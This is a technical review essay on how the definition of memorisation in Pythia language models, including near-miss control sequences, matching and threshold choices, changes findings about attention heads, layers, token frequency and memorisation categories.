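For Pythia, *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* reports that sequences with nearly all suffix tokens correct cluster close to fully memorised ones in the model's final layer. It also finds that when a model gets half of a suffix right, the correct tokens mostly come first. A borderline sequence may therefore look like memorised text before the first error and like ordinary text after it. If a researcher measures only the early positions, or feeds the model the true suffix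 instead of its own output, the sequence will look more like memorised text.

*Guess or Recall?* trained small neural networks to recognise memorised Pythia sequences from attention weights alone. The networks classed about 10% of non-memorised sequences as memorised, and about 3% of memorised sequences as non-memorised. Some of the misclassified non-memorised sequences will be ordinary classification errors, so the 10% is only a rough hint of how many controls resemble memorised text.

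### How much they shrink a difference

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes a standard statistical model for two groups that each contain some members of the other. In this model, each observed group is a mixture of the two pure groups in some proportion. The application to memorisation that follows is derived from this model and is not a published finding.

Suppose that a researcher measures some quantity, such as attention or gradient size. Let μ_M be its mean for text that the model processes as memorised, μ_N its mean for other text, and Δ = μ_M − μ_N the true difference. If a share c of the controls behaves like memorised text, the mean of the control set is:

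(1 − c)μ_N + cμ_M = μ_N + cΔ

If a share g of the memorised set behaves like controls, for example because the model guessed the suffix, the mean of the memorised set is:

(1 − g)μ_M + gμ_N = μ_M − gΔ

Subtracting the first mean from the second gives the measured difference:

measured difference = (1 − c − g) × Δ

With c = 0.2 and g = 0, the measured difference is 0.8Δ, or 20% smaller than the true one. The sample size needed to detect a difference is proportional to the inverse square of that difference, so the study would need 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56 times as many sequences. The table gives the same calculation for other values of c, with g = 0.

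| Share of controls that behave like memorised text | Measured difference | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98Δ | 1.04 times |
| 4.5% | 0.955Δ | 1.10 times |
| 10% | 0.90Δ | 1.23 times |
| 20% | 0.80Δ | 1.56 times |
| 33% | 0.67Δ | 2.25 times |

When c is small, each percentage point adds about 2% to the required sample. Edwards, Haynes and colleagues (2005) calculate the same kind of increase in *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors*, for genetic studies in which some patients have the wrong diagnosis. The figures in the table are slightly too low, because mixing two kinds of text also makes the control set more varied. If Δ equals one standard deviation within each pure group, the factor for c = 0.2 rises from 1.56 to about 1.69.

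The formula also works when borderline sequences behave only partly like memorised ones. If a sequence is halfway between the two means, it counts as half a memorised sequence, and c is the average of these fractions over the whole control set. The 4.5% in Stoehr and colleagues' data is therefore close to the maximum effect of the paragraphs they left out. If those paragraphs were halfway on average, including them would have shrunk the gap by about 2%.

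Random Pythia controls probably contain few borderline sequences. The 12B model memorised 1.62% of its training sequences. If borderline sequences outnumbered memorised ones by a third, as they did for GPT-Neo, they would make up about 2% of the controls. This estimate is rough because the models, suffix lengths and text selection differ. A more sensitive test would find more, as Cooper and colleagues did when they compared OLMo 2 with unseen text, but many of those passages may show only a faint trace of training.

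Published averages can also set an upper limit on c. In Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's comparison, the top token's margin over the runner-up averaged 8.79 on memorised sequences and 2.01 on controls. This margin cannot be negative, so even if all the other controls had a margin of zero, at most 2.01/8.79, or 23%, of the controls could have averaged 8.79. Ordinary text has a margin well above zero, so the real share must be considerably lower. Borderline sequences therefore cannot account for the large gap between the two averages, and may have slightly narrowed it.

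A researcher who knew c and g could undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured difference by 1 − c − g. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) uses the same factor to correct the training of a classifier on mixed groups. But nobody has a reliable value of c for memorisation.

### When the difference does not simply shrink

The formula applies to means. For a measure that ranks sequences, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a random memorised sequence scores higher than a random control. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) gives a formula for mixed groups in which the distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor:

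measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − c − g) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With c = 0.2 and g = 0, a perfect measure would have an AUC of only 0.9. The ranking of measures is more stable. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), the classifier with the best AUC on the mixed groups also has the best AUC on the pure groups. A researcher could therefore find the right feature of the model and still underestimate how well it identifies memorised text.

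The same reasoning applies to very high accuracies. With equal numbers of memorised and control tokens, a perfect detector of memorisation would match a fraction 1 − (c + g)/2 of the labels. Slonski's neuron matches 99% of them. If it is a true detector of memorisation, c and g can add up to no more than about 2%. If they add up to more, the neuron may be responding to something else that differs between the two sets.

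All of this assumes that the borderline sequences in the control set are typical memorised text mislabelled as non-memorised. But each one has at least one position where the model ranked a wrong token above the correct one, so they are not a random sample of memorised text. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) notes that simple models of label error do not cover errors that depend on the individual item, as these do.

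Suppose, as an invented example, that an attention head is most active when two continuations compete. Its average activity is 2 on memorised text, 1 on ordinary text and 6 on borderline sequences. If borderline sequences make up 20% of the controls, the control mean is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, and the difference between memorised text and controls disappears. If they make up 30%, the control mean is 2.5, and the difference changes sign. If the head were instead less active on borderline sequences than on ordinary text, the measured difference would be larger than the true one.

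Comparisons between models can also go wrong, because c may depend on the model. In the e-mail experiment by Hayes and colleagues, sampling could in principle produce 7.8% of the suffixes that Pythia 2.8B missed under greedy decoding, and 13.4% of those that Pythia 12B missed. If all of these behaved like memorised text, the measured difference would be 0.92Δ for the smaller model and 0.87Δ for the larger. A researcher might then conclude that memorised text stands out less in the larger model, even if Δ were the same in both. The true effect is probably smaller, since these percentages include suffixes with very low probabilities.

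In medical research, *The effect of disease misclassification* explains that diagnostic errors unrelated to a risk factor only make its effect harder to detect, but errors related to it can produce a false finding. In memorisation research, errors in classifying sequences are likely to be related to duplication count, genre and model size.

Borderline sequences could also affect the search that led Stoehr and colleagues to their attention head, because it penalises any change to the model's output on the controls. If borderline controls relied on the same parameters as memorised text, the penalty would discourage changes to those parameters, and the search might miss them. A few such sequences could therefore change which part of the model a study identifies, as well as how large an effect it reports.

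### How matching can bring in more of them

Matching the controls to the memorised set in duplication count and genre rules out both as explanations for a difference between the sets, but it can also raise c.

To match on duplication count, the researcher has to find sequences that occur hundreds of times but still fail the test. Let m be the share of such sequences that pass and b the share that are near misses. The share of near misses among the failures is then:

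c = b / (1 − m)

Duplication increases m, which leaves fewer failures to choose from. It probably increases b too, since Hayes and colleagues found that the gap between greedy and sampled extraction widens with repetition. Invented figures show how strong the combined effect could be:

| | Pass | Near miss | Clear failure | Near misses among the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare text | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% |
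| Heavily duplicated text | 40% | 20% | 40% | 33% |

In this example, random controls would barely affect the measured difference, but matched controls would reduce it by a third. The researcher might then conclude that duplication explained a third of the original difference, even though the true difference had not changed. The researcher can check for this by removing the near misses from the matched controls. If the difference returns to its original size, the near misses are a likely cause, although the remaining controls may also be less predictable.

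Matching on genre can have the same effect. Suppose the memorised set contains many software licences. The matching controls would be licences that the model failed to complete, and many of these would differ from a memorised licence by only a name or a single word.

Lasy and colleagues tried to get round this by matching prompts on meaning. They paired each borderline prompt with a non-memorised control that the model represented similarly, but whose continuation had little overlap with the training text. For example, they paired a sentence about a South Korean fencer with one about a South Korean sprinter. They also required the model's next token for the control to be the one that would have continued the memorised passage. Using these pairs, they found a circuit (a small set of connections within the model that accounts for a behaviour) containing 0.43% of the model's connections.

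The circuit performed much worse when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired sentence. They consider this normal because such replacements produce activations unlike those the model usually processes. They also accept that the circuits may be an artefact of how they built the pairs. So a control set can be closely matched and free of near misses, but the stricter the selection, the harder it is to know whether a result applies to other text.

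### The cost of removing them

Dropping every near miss removes predictable text as well as memorised text. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and gets each token right with a fixed probability that depends only on how predictable the text is. The table shows how many of the failures would meet Stoehr and colleagues' rule for controls, which requires an exact-match length of 10 or less.

| Chance of getting each token right | Failures that the rule keeps |
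|---|---|
| 50% | more than 99.9% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 97% | 36% |

The rule keeps nearly all of the unpredictable text but only about a third of the most predictable, even though the example involves no memorisation. Stoehr and colleagues removed only 4.5% of the failures in their data, so the effect on the control average must have been small. It would be much larger in a matched set where a third of the failures were near misses.

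Measures that depend on the model's confidence are especially vulnerable to borderline sequences. When a model gives the correct token a probability of p, the gradient of its error with respect to that token's raw score has size 1 − p, which is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. Any text that the model predicts confidently will therefore tend to have small gradients, whether or not the model has memorised it. Stoehr and colleagues explain the larger gradients of their controls this way. They also found that changing one token of the prompt disrupts the continuation of a control more than that of a memorised paragraph, and suggest that this is because the model can more easily switch to an equally likely alternative when the text is less probable.

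The difference they reported between layers is harder to explain by likelihood alone, but it could reflect genre. They found that splitting the paragraphs by likelihood instead of exact match selected more code, perhaps because code has fewer plausible alternatives at each step. *Guess or Recall?*, which interprets their attention head differently, reports that even with the exact-match split, 54% of the samples in their dataset are code.

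An extreme definition of the controls can also change which tokens they contain. For example, *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* examined sequences for which the model predicted no suffix token correctly. In Pythia 1B, the average token frequency in these sequences dropped by about 0.98 billion occurrences where the suffix began, while in memorised sequences it rose by about 0.10 billion. The selection rule probably explains much of the drop, because the model must get the first suffix token wrong and is more likely to do so when that token is rare. A researcher who compared the model's activity on the two sets at this point would be comparing rare tokens with common ones.

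In a parallel case from medicine, *Different definitions of atopic dermatitis* compares two ways of choosing healthy controls for a study of eczema in two groups of children. The strict definition excluded any child with a possible sign of the disease, which left 18% of the first group and 22% of the second as neither patients nor controls. Switching from the looser definition to the strict one raised the odds ratio for mutations in a gene linked to eczema from 1.8 to 2.4 in the first group and from 1.9 to 2.2 in the second.

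The excluded children in the first group had an odds ratio of 2.5, much like the patients, so the looser control group probably contained undiagnosed cases. In the second group their odds ratio was 1.4, but the confidence interval, from 0.7 to 3.2, is too wide to tell whether the same was true there. Stricter controls gave a larger effect both times, but only measuring the excluded children gave any indication of why. The ranges of uncertainty also overlapped, so the increase may be partly due to chance.

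Choosing very clean controls can also introduce new differences from the cases. *Exome-Wide Association Study Reveals Several Susceptibility Genes and Pathways* discusses genetic studies that choose older healthy people as controls because they have had more time to develop the disease. These controls are more reliably healthy, but they also differ from the patients in age. Similarly, training sequences with no correct suffix tokens are less likely to be memorised, but they are also less like memorised text in other respects.

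### Ways to handle the borderline band

Leaving out a middle band, as Stoehr and colleagues did, is easy. The band's limits are somewhat arbitrary, so a study should report how many sequences fall inside it and what they look like. It should also give the main result with the band included among the controls, with it excluded, and for the band alone. If the first two results are close, the treatment of borderline sequences hardly matters. If they differ widely, the third can show whether the band resembles memorised text or has some other unusual property.

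With a continuous score, the researcher does not have to divide the sequences into memorised and non-memorised. They can plot attention or gradient size against the score and see whether the measurement changes gradually or suddenly. The choice of score still matters, because one early error can lower the exact-match length and the memorisation score far more than the logarithm of the extraction probability. All three scores also increase with predictability, so a smooth trend can appear without any memorisation. Including unseen text of similar predictability in the same plot would help to distinguish the effect of memorisation from that of predictability.

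Reporting several thresholds shows whether a conclusion depends on one of them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights*, measured what share of the short token runs in the true suffix also appeared anywhere in the model's output. They counted a sequence as memorised if the share was above 0.5, and varied the length of the runs. With single tokens, all the Pythia models ended up memorising 19% to 22% of sequences, and model size made no clear difference during training. With runs of five tokens, the 6.9B model reached about 3%, but the 160M model stayed below 1%.

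The single-token version is too lenient to identify memorisation, since common words will appear in almost any output. But the comparison shows that changing the measure can affect whether model size seems to matter. If a result holds at several thresholds, the choice of threshold probably did not cause it. Agreement between thresholds does less to rule out predictability or genre as an explanation, because these can affect every version of the test in the same way.

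Researchers can also retest the controls. The extraction probability identifies controls that sampling could reproduce, and a longer prefix may reveal others. In *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, the number of fully memorised sequences rose almost exponentially with prompt length, and more steeply for larger models. Researchers could also follow Lasy and colleagues by supplying the correct token at the model's first error and checking whether it then continues correctly.

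Predictable text is more likely to pass all of these checks, so removing every control that passes would again leave text that is harder to predict. A better approach would be to flag these sequences, keep them as a separate group and compare them with unseen text of the same genre and probability. If the flagged sequences have stronger attention patterns or different gradients than the unseen text, training on them is a plausible reason. If the two groups look the same, the measure may reflect predictability, which could also partly explain the original difference between memorised sequences and controls.

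## Do findings about memorisation change with the definition?

Studies of Pythia differ in what they count as memorised and in which of the remaining sequences they count as non-memorised. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth and colleagues) compares memorised sequences with everything else in the Pile. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Chen, Han and Miyao) compares sequences that have every suffix token correct with sequences that have none. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier) looks for different kinds of memorisation in the model's attention. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) compares two models instead of two sets of text. Huang, Yang and Potts continued training from the same Pythia checkpoint twice, with and without certain passages in the data, so the comparison model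 was never trained on those passages.

| Study | Memorised | Non-memorised | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prashanth and colleagues | all 32 suffix tokens correct | the rest of the Pile, estimated by subtraction | different factors predict three kinds of memorisation |
| Chen and colleagues | all suffix tokens correct | no suffix token correct | token frequency and the model's uncertainty change where the suffix begins |
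| Zhang and colleagues | over half of the suffix's short token runs appear in the output | half or fewer appear | properties of the text affect the two groups differently |
| Dentan and colleagues | all 32 suffix tokens correct | any failure | attention separates guessed, recalled and non-memorised text |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 tokens correct from a prefix of at most 32 | passages that the comparison model never saw | one exposure is too few for long verbatim memorisation |
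| Stoehr and colleagues | all 50 suffix tokens correct | first error within 11 tokens | an attention head in an early layer is involved in memorisation |

Some of these findings have been shown to depend on the rule, either by a study that applied two rules to the same text or by arithmetic from the rule itself. Others may plausibly depend on it, but nobody has tested this.

### Findings that depend on the rule

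The same output can have different labels under different rules. In the invented court record from the forecasting study, the model writes "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax" instead of "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud", which earns a memorisation score of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues ignore position and count how many of the true suffix's token runs appear anywhere in the output:

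| Length of run | Runs in the true suffix | Also in the output | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | memorised |
| 2 tokens | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | memorised |
| 3 tokens | 8 | 3 | 0.38 | non-memorised |

Zhang and colleagues credit their cut-off of 0.5 to Biderman and colleagues and to Prashanth and colleagues, but both of those groups require all 32 tokens to match. A sequence that Zhang and colleagues count as memorised would therefore often count as non-memorised in the studies they build on.

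In their results, model size makes no clear difference with single tokens but does with runs of five, so the finding changes with the rule on the same data. The contrast is not entirely clear, because another count in the same paper, also based on single tokens, rises from about 59,000 memorised sequences for the 70M model to more than 176,000 for the 12B model.

The drop in token frequency that Chen and colleagues report for unmemorised sequences, 0.98 billion occurrences in Pythia 1B against a rise of 0.10 billion for memorised ones, depends almost entirely on their rule. They conclude that rare first tokens make a sequence easier to forget. But in ordinary training text there is nothing special about the point where a researcher ends the prompt, so across all sequences the average change there should be about zero. Let f be the share of sequences that are memorised, a the average change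 in those sequences and b the average change in all the others. Then:

f × a + (1 − f) × b = 0, so b = −a × f / (1 − f)

With a = 0.10 billion and f = 2%, b is about −0.002 billion. If every failure counted as non-memorised, the drop would be about 1/500 of the reported size.

Half-memorised sequences fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues used 16-token suffixes in this experiment, and in half-memorised sequences the frequency fell near the middle of the suffix. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its predictions over possible tokens, also rose midway through the suffix for half-memorised sequences and at the start for unmemorised ones. Both changes happen where the model starts to make mistakes, which for unmemorised sequences is, by definition, the first suffix token.

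Chen and colleagues also conclude that larger models memorise most of their sequences less firmly, because a longer suffix removes more sequences from their memorised sets. But this compares counts, and larger models have more memorised sequences to begin with. Figures from Biderman and colleagues imply that, in the standard suite, the 70M model lost a larger share of its memorised sequences than the 12B model when the suffix length doubled.

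Zhang and colleagues studied how several properties of the text relate to memorisation in Pythia 12B, treating the two groups separately:

| Property | Memorised group | Non-memorised group |
|---|---|---|
| More common tokens | score roughly stable | score rises |
| Less predictable prompt | score falls from about 0.8 to 0.7 | score falls from about 0.2 to 0 |
| Text harder to compress | score falls from about 0.8 to 0.7 | score falls from about 0.3 to nearly 0 |

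The paper measures predictability by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. It measures compression by the length of the text in Huffman coding, which gives shorter codes to more common symbols. The paper calls a long code "higher compressibility", although a longer code means the text is harder to compress.

They interpret the differences between the groups as differences in how the properties act. But they formed the groups using the score itself, which limits how far it can vary within each group. Suppose, as an invented example, that scores are evenly spread from 0 to 0.8 for text with rare tokens and from 0.2 to 1 for text with common tokens. With a cut-off of 0.5, the averages are:

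| | Rare tokens | Common tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Memorised | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Non-memorised | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Share memorised | 37.5% | 62.5% | 25 points |

Splitting the sequences into memorised and non-memorised groups halves the apparent effect in each group and hides the sequences that cross between them. Under the exact-match rule, every memorised sequence has a score of 1, so no property of the text can affect scores within that group. The separate effects for memorised text can therefore appear only under a looser rule.

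The same problem affects Zhang and colleagues' robustness test. Shuffling the prefix tokens lowered scores in the memorised group by up to 0.5 but hardly changed those in the non-memorised group. They infer that memorised text relies more on precise context. This may be right, but most scores in the non-memorised group were already below 0.3, so they could not fall far.

Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models have fewer newly memorised sequences and more newly forgotten ones. A sequence is newly memorised if a model memorises it and no smaller model does, and newly forgotten if at least one smaller model memorises it but the model itself does not. With two-token runs, the newly memorised rate fell from 31.7% to 5.7% as models grew. With ten-token runs, the newly forgotten rate rose from 0% for the 70M model to 20% for the 12B model.

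Some of this trend follows from the definitions. The 70M model has no smaller model to compare with, so its newly forgotten rate has to be zero, and each larger model has more predecessors than the last. Suppose that eight models each had the same independent chance p of memorising any sequence. For the m-th model, the rates would be:

newly memorised = p × (1 − p)^(m−1)

newly forgotten = (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)^(m−1))

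With p = 0.5, the newly memorised rate falls from 50% for the first model to 0.4% for the eighth, and the newly forgotten rate rises from 0% to 49.6%, even though the models are equally good at memorising. Real models agree far more than this on which sequences they memorise. Comparing each model with one smaller model at a time would measure forgetting more fairly. By that measure, the 12B model still reproduces 88% to 96% of what each smaller model memorised.

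### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

Prashanth and colleagues argue that treating memorisation as one phenomenon hides differences in its causes. They took the published lists for the deduplicated Pythia models, leaving out the 160M model because its list looked anomalous, and sorted the sequences by simple rules:

- Recited sequences have at least six duplicates in the training data. Many are Bible verses, licences and web-page code.
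- Reconstructed sequences follow a repeating or counting pattern, such as a list of consecutive numbers, that a model could continue without having seen it.
- Recollected sequences are everything else on the list.

The share of recollected text grows with model size. For the 12B model, however, the percentages in the paper do not match its own counts:

| | 70M | 12B, as printed | 12B, from the counts |
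|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | 88.1% | 84.6% | 83.7% |
| Reconstructed | 7.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Recollected | 4.5% | 11.3% | 13.3% |

Prashanth and colleagues conjecture that the 12B model had a breakthrough in generalising complex templates late in training, but they base this on percentages that are probably wrong. The printed share of reconstructed text jumps from 3.0% to 4.1% in the last part of training. According to the counts, however, the number of reconstructed sequences grew by about 8,000 between each pair of checkpoints, including the last, and their share stayed close to 3%.

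To test whether the three categories were useful, a separate statistical model was trained for each to predict which sequences Pythia had memorised. Together, these models predicted memorisation better than a single model for all text, and mostly better than three models based on an automatically chosen split, although precision was low for recollected text. Rare sequences were more likely to be memorised if they had more duplicates or contained no rare tokens. Among sequences with at least six duplicates, the exact number hardly mattered.

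*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* tested duplicate thresholds of 1 and 10 in place of 5, and neither was generally better. The paper did not vary the 32-token rule, and it acknowledges that the rule leaves out partial memorisation. It also says that recited and reconstructed text might largely stop counting as memorised under a counterfactual definition like that of Lesci and colleagues. For example, a model that can count will continue a list of numbers whether or not it has trained on that list, so a correct continuation would not show memorisation under that definition.

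Huang and colleagues argue that memorisation after a single exposure is probably an illusion, although the recollected category seems to suggest that a model can memorise a passage from very few exposures. Of the sequences that Pythia 6.9B had memorised in their sample, 94% occurred at least once in every five million training examples. The remaining 6% were templates, slight variants of common text, predictable patterns or combinations of frequent phrases. When they inserted new passages into the training data once, using a batch size of 128, an eighth of the size used to train Pythia, the 6.9B model could reproduce only about 12 tokens in a row. Their conclusion applies to long passages, since reproducing 12 tokens would count as memorisation under a 10-token test.

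### Guessed or recalled

Dentan and colleagues tested whether the three categories correspond to different attention patterns. They gave Pythia 64-token sequences and recorded how strongly each token attended to every earlier one, which gives a 64-by-64 grid for each attention head. They combined the heads in each layer by taking the maximum or the average, and trained convolutional neural networks on the results. These networks detect a pattern wherever it appears in a grid, which suits attention because a repeated phrase produces a diagonal line whose position depends on where the phrase occurs.

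The researchers compared 54 ways of grouping sequences, each with a non-memorised class. The groupings differed in how they divided memorised text by duplication, by whether it was code and by how far the prefix determined the suffix. For each grouping, they trained eight versions of the network on each of three Pythia models (2.8B, 6.9B and 12B), using 4,000 training and 2,000 test samples per class. They evaluated every network after each of three passes through its training data, which gave 144,000 test predictions per class.

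They judged each grouping by its worst-recognised class, using the F1 score. If P is the share of the network's predictions for a class that are correct, and R the share of that class that it finds, then:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Random guessing would give an F1 of 25% with four classes and 33.3% with three, so the last column rescales the scores to put chance at 0% and a perfect score at 100%.

| Grouping | Lowest F1 | Rescaled |
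|---|---|---|
| non-memorised, recited, reconstructed, recollected | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| best grouping with four classes | 72.8% | 63.7% |
| non-memorised, reconstructed, all other memorised text | 87.7% | 81.6% |
| non-memorised, guessed, recalled | 89.0% | 83.6% |

In the winning grouping, a memorised sequence counts as guessed if the prefix largely determines the suffix. This includes all reconstructed sequences, plus those whose prefix and suffix share enough wording, as measured by ROUGE. All other memorised sequences count as recalled, whether they occur a few times or thousands in the training data.

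Recollected text had the lowest score of the categories in the older grouping, and the networks often confused it with the other kinds. Dentan and colleagues conclude that it is not a distinct form of memorisation, and that duplication makes memorisation more likely without changing the attention pattern behind it. However, their networks received only attention combined across heads, and the researchers kept training short to favour obvious differences. They could have missed a distinction confined to a few heads, or to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

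The broader "guessed" class is also not clearly better than the older "reconstructed" one. Its minimum F1 is 1.3 points higher, but its average over the three classes is lower (89.9% against 90.7%). Most of the improvement over the older grouping comes from merging recited and recollected text.

The number of kinds of memorisation that attention seems to support depends on how researchers group the sequences, and Dentan and colleagues tested this directly. They also varied how much overlap a sequence needed to count as a guess. The minimum F1 was 88% to 89% with both ROUGE thresholds set anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, but fell to 77% at 0.2.

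### Early layers and late layers

To find out which layers mattered for each class, Dentan and colleagues calculated which attention weights would raise a network's score for the correct class. They subtracted the average result for the other classes, removed negative values and multiplied what was left by the attention that the model had actually paid. In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, the results were:

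| Class | Most important layers | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed | lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 | links between similar parts of the text, such as repetitions |
| Recalled | highest layers, with a peak at the last | each token attends to the few tokens just before it |
| Non-memorised | middle layers | none reported as typical |

These results may explain an apparent conflict between two earlier studies. Stoehr and colleagues linked memorisation to an attention head in an early layer. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, found that late layers matter. They switched off one attention block at a time in several models, including GPT-Neo 1.3B. Switching off a late block reduced verbatim memorisation but largely preserved the model's other abilities, and reasoning suffered less than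 language understanding. They tested only greedy decoding and never switched off several blocks together.

Dentan and colleagues suggest that the two studies covered different kinds of memorised text. Code makes up 54% of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset, and its strict syntax often lets a model work out the suffix from the prefix. The early head would then be a mechanism for guessing, and late blocks would matter mainly for recalled text. On this account, both findings are correct, and whether memorisation appears early or late in a model depends on the mix of text in the memorised set.

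The proportion of code only weakly supports this explanation, because code and guessed text differ. When Dentan and colleagues grouped sequences into non-memorised text, memorised code and other memorised text, the lowest F1 was 75.6%, compared with 89.0% for the guessed and recalled grouping. Also, some memorised code is boilerplate that occurs thousands of times. Counting how many of the samples meet the definition of guessed text would be a better check.

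However, an experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that early layers are involved in more than guessing, at least in a small model. They copied internal values from a 160M model that had memorised certain passages into a twin that had never seen them. For most layers, using the twin's own component then produced the next memorised token more than half as often as copying that component's output from the first model too. For a few components in layers 1, 3 and 4, the figure was about 30%, which suggests that these components hold memorised information. The passages were new web text and randomly shuffled versions of it, and a model can't guess shuffled text from its syntax.

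The three groups also used different models and methods. The networks in *Guess or Recall?* show where attention differs between classes, but not whether the model needs that attention to reproduce the text. Repeating Menta and colleagues' experiment separately on guessed and recalled sequences would test the explanation directly, and Dentan and colleagues propose this as future work. Until someone runs that test, it is plausible but not established that the early-layer and late-layer findings depend on the type of memorised text.

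### Where dependence is only plausible

Two studies disagree about whether unpredictable prompts help or hinder memorisation. Zhang and colleagues found lower memorisation scores for sequences with less predictable prompts. Prashanth and colleagues found in their statistical models that unpredictable prompts were associated with more memorisation, except for reconstructed text. They suggest that an unusual prompt often comes before only one continuation and so identifies it.

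The different rules for memorisation probably don't explain this. Chen and colleagues require an exact match, as Prashanth and colleagues do, yet they found that the model was more certain while reading the prompts of memorised sequences, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues. A more likely reason is that the statistical models hold the predictability of the continuation fixed, while the other two studies do not. Memorised text tends to be predictable throughout, but among sequences with equally predictable continuations, an unusual prompt may be a sign that the model is relying on memory. The statistical models also include the predictability of the prompt, the continuation and the whole sequence at once, and these overlap so much that their separate weights are hard to interpret.

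Findings about frequently repeated text also appear to conflict. Prashanth and colleagues found that perplexity was almost the same for memorised and non-memorised sequences when both had many duplicates. Zhang and colleagues found that non-memorised sequences with more than about 20 repetitions had scores close to zero, which suggests that the model did very badly on them. The different rules could well explain this. Under the exact-match rule, a frequently repeated sequence with one wrong token counts as non-memorised, though its perplexity should be close to that of memorised text. With a cut-off of 0.5, that sequence counts as memorised, and only clear failures remain in the non-memorised group. But Zhang and colleagues sampled only 1,000 sequences, so their result for frequently repeated, non-memorised sequences may rest on very few cases.

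Nobody has tested whether the attention results depend on the 32-token rule, which all 54 groupings in *Guess or Recall?* share. Dentan and colleagues varied how they grouped the sequences that pass the test, but not the threshold for passing. They sampled each class at random and describe no step that removes near misses from the non-memorised class. If that class was drawn at random from all sequences that fail, only about 2% of it would be near misses, too few to change the F1 scores much.

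The networks' errors could be more informative about the extraction threshold than their overall accuracy. The networks classed 10% of non-memorised samples as memorised in a test with equally many samples per class, but non-memorised sequences vastly outnumber memorised ones in the full training data. At the same error rates, the networks would wrongly class six to nine non-memorised sequences as memorised for every memorised sequence they recognised. Some of these misclassified sequences could have fallen just short of the threshold.

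Moving the threshold could also change which layers are assigned to each class. The method subtracts what each class shares with the others, so if the non-memorised class contained many near misses that the model processes like recalled text, part of the pattern for recalled text would cancel out. Adding near misses as a separate class would test this. If the networks confused near misses mainly with recalled text, the 32-token rule would be dividing sequences that the model processes in much the same way. If the networks instead confused near misses mainly with clear failures, the rule would be close to a real boundary in the model's behaviour.
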